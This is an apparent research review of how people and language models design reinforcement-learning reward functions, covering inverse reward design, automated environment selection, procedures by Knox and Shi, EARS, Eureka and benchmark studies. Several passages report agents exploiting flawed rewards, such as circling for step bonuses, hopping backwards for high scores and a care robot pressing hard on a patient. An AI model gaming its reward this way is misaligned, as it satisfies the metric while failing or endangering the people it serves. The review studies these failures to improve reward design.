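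When runs clearly succeed or fail, a designer may not need an expert to rank them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a system that keeps old runs and, before training an agent with a new reward function, checks whether the function ranks the successful runs above the failed ones.

### The written function as evidence

All these checks require someone to have thought of the relevant situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to handle situations the designer never considered. The robot treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one and takes into account where the designer expected to use it.

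Their model assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If r is the true reward function, r̂ is the written one and M is that environment, then

P(r̂ | r, M) ∝ exp(β × E[true return of the behaviour that r̂ produces in M])

The number β sets how competent the designer is. At β = 0, designers write functions at random, and a high β means they rarely write one that works badly. Bayes' rule then reverses the question, from what a designer would write to what the designer probably wants:

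P(r | r̂, M) ∝ P(r̂ | r, M) × P(r)

Suppose a designer tests a robot in a yard where it can reach its target by taking six steps over dirt or four over grass. The designer wants to protect the grass, so they write a reward function that gives -1 for each step on dirt and -3 for each step on grass. The dirt route totals -6 and the grass route -12, so the robot takes the dirt route.

For simplicity, suppose the designer could have written only this function or one that sends the robot over the grass, and let β be 0.5. If the written numbers are the true ones, the designer had a 95% chance of writing the function that leads to the dirt route. If the true numbers are the other way round, the dirt route is worth -18 and the grass route -4, and the designer had about a 0.1% chance of writing that function. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the designer prefers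 dirt is now 99.9%.

The robot learns nothing about lava, because the yard had none. The true reward for lava doesn't affect what either route is worth, so every possible value of that reward remains as likely as it was at the start.

Now put the robot in a new yard. It can take one step on dirt and three on lava, or go around in eight steps on dirt. The designer never mentioned lava, so the written function gives it 0. Suppose the robot considers three values for lava equally likely:

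| True reward per step on lava | Route over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | -31 | -8 |
| 0 | -1 | -8 |
| 10 | 29 | -8 |
| **Average** | **-1** | **-8** |
| **Worst case** | **-31** | **-8** |

A robot that takes the written function literally drives over the lava, and so does one that maximises average reward, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava. They acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

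In their simulations, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that optimized the reward function as written, even when they had no sensor for lava. The method did worse when the robot relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting ones later, and the robot chose a target for which the readings matched.

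No people took part in the experiments; the "designers" were programs, and in the simpler experiments they picked the written reward function at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work both studies with human designers and models of designers who make systematic errors.

### Does the model fit people who rank states?

Ranking states from best to worst is a systematic error of this kind. The model can still handle this error if the resulting reward function works where the designer tested it, as most participants' functions did when food and water were in neighbouring corners.

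P23's function, [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], is a promising case. It produces trips for food when the food is three steps from the water, and so does the goal's own function, [0, 0, 1, 1]. A robot told that P23 had tested only that layout should consider both functions possible. With the food nine steps away, they disagree:

| Average reward per step, food nine steps away | Staying at the water | Trips for food |
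|---|---|---|
| P23's function | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| The goal's function | 0 | 0.23 |
| **Worst case** | **0** | **0.23** |

A cautious robot would make the trips, as P23 wanted. But the example is favourable, because adding 1 to every number in the goal's function would describe the same task yet change the worst cases and make the robot stay at the water. Since rewards are meaningful only in comparison with each other, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss several ways to choose a common reference point.

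The robot also needs accurate information about which layouts the designer tested. If it were programmed to assume that P23 had checked all 12 placements, it would treat the function as evidence that staying at the water is good when the food is far away, and the method would reinforce the mistake. The method also assumes that a function works in the layouts its designer tested, which is false for the five or six people whose functions failed even in the easy layout.

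A better model would account for designers' habit of mixing the value of a state into its reward, which Marklund and colleagues call conflation, and would infer the reward alone. A positive number for "hungry only" would then be weak evidence that the designer wants the agent to be hungry. No published version of inverse reward design seems to do this.

### One function for each environment

Writing one function that works everywhere often means fixing the behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate function for each environment and used inverse reward design to combine them:

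P(r | r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ) ∝ P(r̂₁ | r, M₁) × … × P(r̂ₙ | r, Mₙ) × P(r)

A candidate for the true reward function becomes likely only if it explains what the person wrote in every environment. The robot then plans with the average of the likely candidates.

In the first study, 30 people moved sliders to set rewards for different terrains on five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) on new environments.

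The Bayesian calculation explains only part of the advantage. When Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the single functions, those functions improved but still did worse than the combined ones.

All the participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, so the studies don't show that the method helps experts. The researchers also showed participants the exact path the robot should take, which real designers have to decide for themselves. In the grid study, everyone used the separate method first, so practice may have improved their results with the single method and tiredness may have worsened them. The arm study varied the order and found the same pattern.

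In further studies on the grid, the method helped people most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were already easy, and with all five, each separate function was about as hard to write as one function covering all the maps. The method saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

By that standard, Hungry Thirsty is a poor candidate, because all four combinations of hunger and thirst can occur in every layout. Working on one layout at a time might still help, because a designer writing a function for the farthest corners would have to watch an agent there and could see it starve.

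### Environments chosen to expose flaws

Someone still has to pick the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan had a program do this. After the designer writes a function, the program estimates which true functions are still plausible and looks for the environment that would best tell them apart. It chooses the environment M with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty:

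H(r | answers so far) - E[H(r | answers so far and the designer's answer in M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one function remains possible. The designer revises the function for the new environment, and the program repeats the search.

In Hungry Thirsty, a program like this should soon propose a layout with food and water far apart. Suppose it is unsure of b in the reward function [0, b, 1, 1]. With the food three steps from the water, the agent makes trips to the food whether b is 0.1 or 0.5, so the designer's answer would reveal little about b. At nine steps, the agent still makes trips if b is 0.1 but stays at the water if b is 0.5.

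He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their institution, who wrote functions for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The program chose the new traffic scenes by expected information, by a simple measure of difficulty (how close the other cars and cones were), or at random. Functions written with the informative scenes led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, in new scenes. The experts also judged the informative scenes the most likely to expose bad behaviour.

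This is the most relevant test of the second approach, because the participants were experts and worked towards their own preferences. But the paper's text gives neither the size of the improvement nor a significance test for the expert study. It reports 36 designs (four rounds × three methods × three random seeds) and doesn't explain how the 14 experts shared them. In a separate experiment with simulated designers, the method outperformed both alternatives at p < 0.05.

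It often found scenes that didn't look the hardest. One was an almost empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function made the car crash. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the researchers' rules. The difficulty measure kept selecting crowded scenes that the experts' earlier revisions had probably already dealt with.

The method needs a simulator that can generate realistic environments and a fast way to compute the best behaviour for each candidate function. Each proposal took about four minutes even in this simplified driving task. He and Dragan say that training a reinforcement learning agent for every candidate would be intractable.

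### Later versions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, replaced open-ended tuning with a series of questions in which the designer chooses the reward function that works best in the training environment from several options. A program selects the most informative comparisons. Their method did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design in test environments. The designer can also set a few weights while the others stay fixed, as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains.

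In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) addressed the case where the model of the designer is wrong. If two sources of evidence imply conflicting reward functions, multiplying their probabilities can give a confident but wrong answer. Their method instead allows for a wider range of reward functions, but this makes behaviour more cautious. They tested it in a toy environment.

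*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes keeping the written reward function and using preferences to learn a correction that is added to it. The rationale is that a few wrong rewards may cause most of the damage. This fits P25's function, since lowering one of its four numbers would have fixed it. On benchmarks with known loopholes, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch.

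These papers evaluate algorithms, and none of them seems to have measured whether experts write better functions with the algorithm's help.

### Making the structure visible

A reward machine describes a task as a set of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents reward machines as a way to make a reward function's logic explicit. In the boat race, for instance, a machine could reward each part of the course once and then move on to the next, so circling would earn nothing more. Because the machine tracks the current stage, it can also express some goals that depend on history. But designers still have to choose the rewards, and the same loophole exists if the machine lets the agent return to an earlier stage and collect its reward again.

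Reward decomposition keeps the function as it is and shows how much each part contributes to the return. For P25's function, with the food nine steps away and no discounting, the breakdown over 200 steps would be roughly this:

| Source of reward | Staying at the water | Trips for food |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -79 |
| Hungry only | 60 | 23 |
| Thirsty only | 0 | -2 |
| Neither | 0 | 41 |
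| **Return** | **60** | **-17** |

With the table, P25 could have quickly seen that the higher return came entirely from a state in which the agent was hungry. The table would also have helped P23, who understood the danger but misjudged its size. Muslimani and colleagues suggest extending their score in a related way, to identify which parts of a function cause it to disagree with the expert.

No study seems to have tested whether reward machines or reward decomposition help people write better reward functions. Researchers could easily test decomposition by adding a table like this one to the Hungry Thirsty notebook for a random half of the participants.

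## Do fixed procedures and language models do better than experts?

Many of the tested aids start from an existing reward function. A designer could instead follow a written procedure from the beginning, or have a language model write the function. Researchers have tested language models much more than procedures, but mostly with benchmark scores, which don't show whether a reward function encodes the task.

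### Four steps from outcomes to weights

Knox says in his lecture that the field has no best practices for reward design yet, but he sketches what they might look like:

1. Choose the simplest set of outcome variables that separates success from failure and better results from worse ones. For each variable, find a per-step version that adds up to its value for the whole run.
2. Combine the variables in a formula with adjustable weights. Knox recommends starting with a weighted sum and trying stubbornly to make it work.
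3. Adjust the weights until the formula ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, the way the designer does.
4. Evaluate the result, and return to an earlier step if necessary.

In Hungry Thirsty, the only outcome variable is the number of steps without hunger. The procedure has no other variables to weigh against it, so it produces the sparse reward function, [0, 0, 1, 1], almost immediately.

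Choosing the variable can be harder than this. In soccer, a reward of +1 for each goal scored and -1 for each goal conceded adds up to the goal difference. One 5–0 win and two 1–0 defeats total +3, while two 1–0 wins and one 1–0 defeat total only +1, so a coach who wants to win matches would need a different variable.

In the third step, the designer ranks whole runs instead of ranking states as in P25's method. Comparing a run spent at the water with one spent making trips for food would show whether a bonus for not being thirsty is too large, but the designer has to think of making that comparison and of placing the food far away.

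No published study seems to have tested whether people write better reward functions when they follow these steps. Knox lists "validated best practices" among the projects he would like to see.

### Asking why each objective matters

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) turned the sketch into a formal process, which they hope people without training could use. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters until there is no more basic reason. For a car journey, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

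Asking this question might have prevented many of the errors in Hungry Thirsty. Thirst matters there only because a thirsty agent can't eat, so thirst would come off the list.

The measurable stand-ins can still be poor. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian could then score worse than one that hits the pedestrian gently. A peak also has no obvious per-step version, because it isn't a sum over steps. One solution is to penalise the car at each step by any amount it exceeds its previous peak. Those penalties add up to the final peak, but the state then has to include the peak so far.

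Next, the designer chooses which variables to put in the reward function. They draw a graph of which variables cause which others, and give each variable a weight that reflects how hard it is to measure and how good it is. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Shi and Knox prove that finding the selection with the lowest total weight is equivalent to the minimum cut problem, a standard network problem that computers can solve quickly.

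This stage can undo some of the benefit of the first. Suppose speed and following distance are the only causes of collisions in the graph, and measuring collisions has a cost of 5 while measuring each cause has a cost of 1. The selection with the lowest total cost is speed and following distance, so the reward function no longer includes collisions. That conflicts with Knox's own advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. A weighted sum of the two causes also can't capture that a short gap is much more dangerous at high speed. A designer could avoid the substitution by assigning higher costs to poor proxies, but would have to notice the problem first.

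Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering "would you rather" questions about made-up trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and an hour is worth between $0 and $64 to a passenger. The first question is whether the passenger would pay $32 to save an hour. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to $1. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the acceptable error.

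Each question divides the remaining possibilities, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also prevents the procedure from detecting a mistake. If the passenger values an hour at $40 and gets the first question wrong, the estimate will end up just below $32 even if they answer every later question correctly.

The paper is purely theoretical. Shi and Knox ran no experiments, and nobody has yet used the process in a published study.

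### Preferences about imagined runs

A related method has at least been tested in simulation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, which designs rewards for tasks where trying out a bad policy is slow or dangerous, such as giving insulin to a patient. Two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few features, write each as a Python function, and estimate the range its total could take over a run.

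A program then generates hypothetical runs by drawing random totals from those ranges. It prompts for a preference between the two runs whose ranking is most uncertain, and it uses the answers to set the weights. The runs in each pair differ in at most two features. Designers need no data from the environment until they train the agent.

The researchers tested EARS on simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and highway traffic. For each simulator, they took two existing reward functions as targets and used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely the new function's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the target's. They used two kinds of description of the goals. One resembled what a careful person might write. The other was more detailed, because a language model had written it after reading the target's code. In EARS, a language model used the description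 to answer the preference questions. For comparison, the researchers also asked a language model to write a reward function directly from the same description.

| Target | Direct, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
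| Lockdown, strict and steady | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

On the sixth target, which balances infections against restrictions, neither approach scored above 0.5 with either description.

Writing the function directly often failed even with the detailed description of the goals. On the first insulin target, this method scored 0.21, hardly better than the 0.16 it scored with no description. These averages come from only three runs each and vary a lot, but they suggest that language models, like people, can get the numbers wrong even when the goals are clear.

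EARS also did well when the researchers computed the preferences from the target instead of asking a language model. That result is less convincing because they used the same 500 runs for scoring as for fitting the rule that produced the preferences.

No people took part in either experiment. Shi and Knox describe an earlier manuscript by Hatgis-Kessell as using a human annotator, but the September 2026 paper leaves that to future work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason about imagined runs that may be physically impossible. They also didn't train agents on the finished functions, so the scores measure how well the functions agree with a target rather than how trained agents behave.

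### Language models against human-written rewards

Much of the work on model-written rewards builds on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its environment, without the reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. It kept the function whose agent did best on the task metric, then gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training and asked for 16 revisions. Each search ran for five rounds and produced 80 functions, and the researchers ran five searches per task. By comparison, participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried an average of four functions.

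Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with human-written reward functions on 29 simulated robot tasks. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human functions, which came with the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these functions on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human functions on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29.

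Both sides were scored on the task metric, which Eureka also used to choose its functions. Every final function was tested with the same training algorithm and settings, so the result may not hold with other algorithms or settings. But the benchmark's designers had tuned those settings to suit the human functions, which gave the human side an advantage.

This is good evidence that an automated search can find rewards that train agents better than a single expert-written function does. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands reward design better than experts do, because the search could test each idea by training an agent.

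Eureka did better still when it started from the human-written reward function. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into rewards. That would fit the Hungry Thirsty study, where participants had the right four states but struggled to choose the numbers.

The task metric also did not measure everything people cared about. When a person gave written feedback on how a simulated humanoid should run, the resulting agent was slower but steadier than the one from the original search. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower agent.

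Without a long search, the results are more mixed. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, researchers compared their own hand-written shaping rewards with functions by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on grid tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. The table shows the average success rate over ten training runs:

| Task | No shaping | Hand-written | Model, one attempt | Model, up to three revisions |
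|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large grid | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

The revised functions were far better than the hand-written ones on KeyCorridor, but agents did best without shaping on LavaGap and FourRooms.

### Which parts of the search help?

Since Eureka, researchers have proposed many refinements, usually testing them on different tasks with different language models. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic rebuilt 14 published methods in one program and compared six of them, including Eureka, on 21 robot control tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search.

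REvolve, which evolves new reward functions from several separate groups of good ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin.

The team then switched 30 design choices on or off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each agent as it was when it earned its highest return, instead of at the end of training
- summarising the feedback for the language model
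- judging candidates by task success
- showing the language model four turns of history

With 30 comparisons and 95% confidence intervals, about one choice would appear to help by chance, so the four that did are probably not all luck. Including reward-engineering advice in the prompt had no clear benefit.

Next, the team started from RDA, a published method in which a model that can interpret images judges candidates from video frames. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped at one that beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This configuration, ERA-U, adds five simple choices to RDA. A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of by video. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, both with and without the tasks used during development.

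The study compares automated methods with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against a human designer with the same budget.

It does test whether the search moves towards the benchmark's hand-written reward function. The team used a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is zero only if the two functions have the same optimal policies. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the search found rewards that trained agents well, but their average distance from the benchmark's own functions rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested. Functions closer to the benchmark's own also didn't tend to produce better scores.

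### High scores for hopping and rocking

That is less worrying than it seems, because at least some of the benchmark's reward functions are wrong. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent had completed its task and how natural its behavior looked, meaning how closely it matched how they expected the task to be done.

In 9 of the 67 clips from HumanoidBench, where a human-shaped robot has to walk or crawl, the policy earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and in some the robot flailed its way forward.

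Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the team also wrote two policies by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

A high score on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a reward function encodes walking or crawling. The fault is in the benchmark's own reward, which experts wrote and other researchers use to measure progress. Methods that rank candidates by this reward will tend to select functions that produce the same odd behaviour, and a more thorough search may make this worse.

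Whether unnatural movement is a failure depends on the task. Someone who only needs a robot to cross a room may not care how it moves. But in Assistax, a set of care tasks, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The ratings matched the benchmark scores well on simple tasks and poorly on harder ones:

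| Set of tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The human raters weren't always the better judges. In Assistax, they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, and they gave higher scores than the benchmark did. Language models that judge from video have the same difficulty. On high-scoring policies, the language model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters.

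The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, so their ratings are weak evidence for general claims about what people want. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but their ratings correlated much less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). The HumanoidBench result is more secure because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and readers can judge the hopping robot for themselves.

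In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had 30 independent raters without expertise watch videos of agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well each followed a written instruction. The raters didn't know how the researchers had designed the rewards. In a task that required chopping vegetables in a given order, agents averaged 1.70 when a language model wrote an ordinary reward function, and 4.47 when it wrote a reward for the choice of subtasks, such as which vegetable to chop next.

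An ordinary function could have expressed the chopping order, but only one of the model's attempts did so correctly. In a second task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one kind before starting on another. An ordinary function couldn't express this rule because the state didn't record the previous delivery, and the model sometimes invented a variable for it. The participants rated only agents that had completed the task, and none of those agents had learned from rewards that an expert wrote from human instructions. The study therefore shows that the form of the reward function affects how well a language model writes it, but not whether the model does better than a person.

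### Do language models rank states too?

No published study seems to have tested whether language models set rewards by ranking states from best to worst. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how far model-written functions were from a target, but didn't examine how the model chose its numbers.

The closest evidence is a fault that *When LLM Reward Design Fails* calls reward flooding. In the large DoorKey task, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One model-written function added 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps forward earned a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

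The total goes wrong in the same way as it does with P25's function. But the language model was rewarding an action, and it could have made this mistake without ranking any states. It may have copied a common kind of shaping from code written by people.

Listing common failures in a model's instructions may help it write better reward functions. In KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 12% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its functions using only the scores, and 71% of the time when its instructions also listed common failures, including rewards that pile up. In DoorKey, the same list raised success from 69% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reward-engineering advice didn't help in the larger benchmark, perhaps because the advice was redundant for Claude Opus 5, or because a list of specific failures is more useful than general tips.

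Researchers could test a language model for myopic ordering by giving it the Hungry Thirsty instructions many times, asking for four numbers each time, and computing the optimal policy for each set in all 12 layouts. They could then compare its failure rate with the experts' 53%. The model may have seen the answer in training because the original study and its data are public, so the researchers should change the story and the rules. They should also run the test without letting the model train agents, since a search that discards bad functions could hide how the model chose its first numbers.
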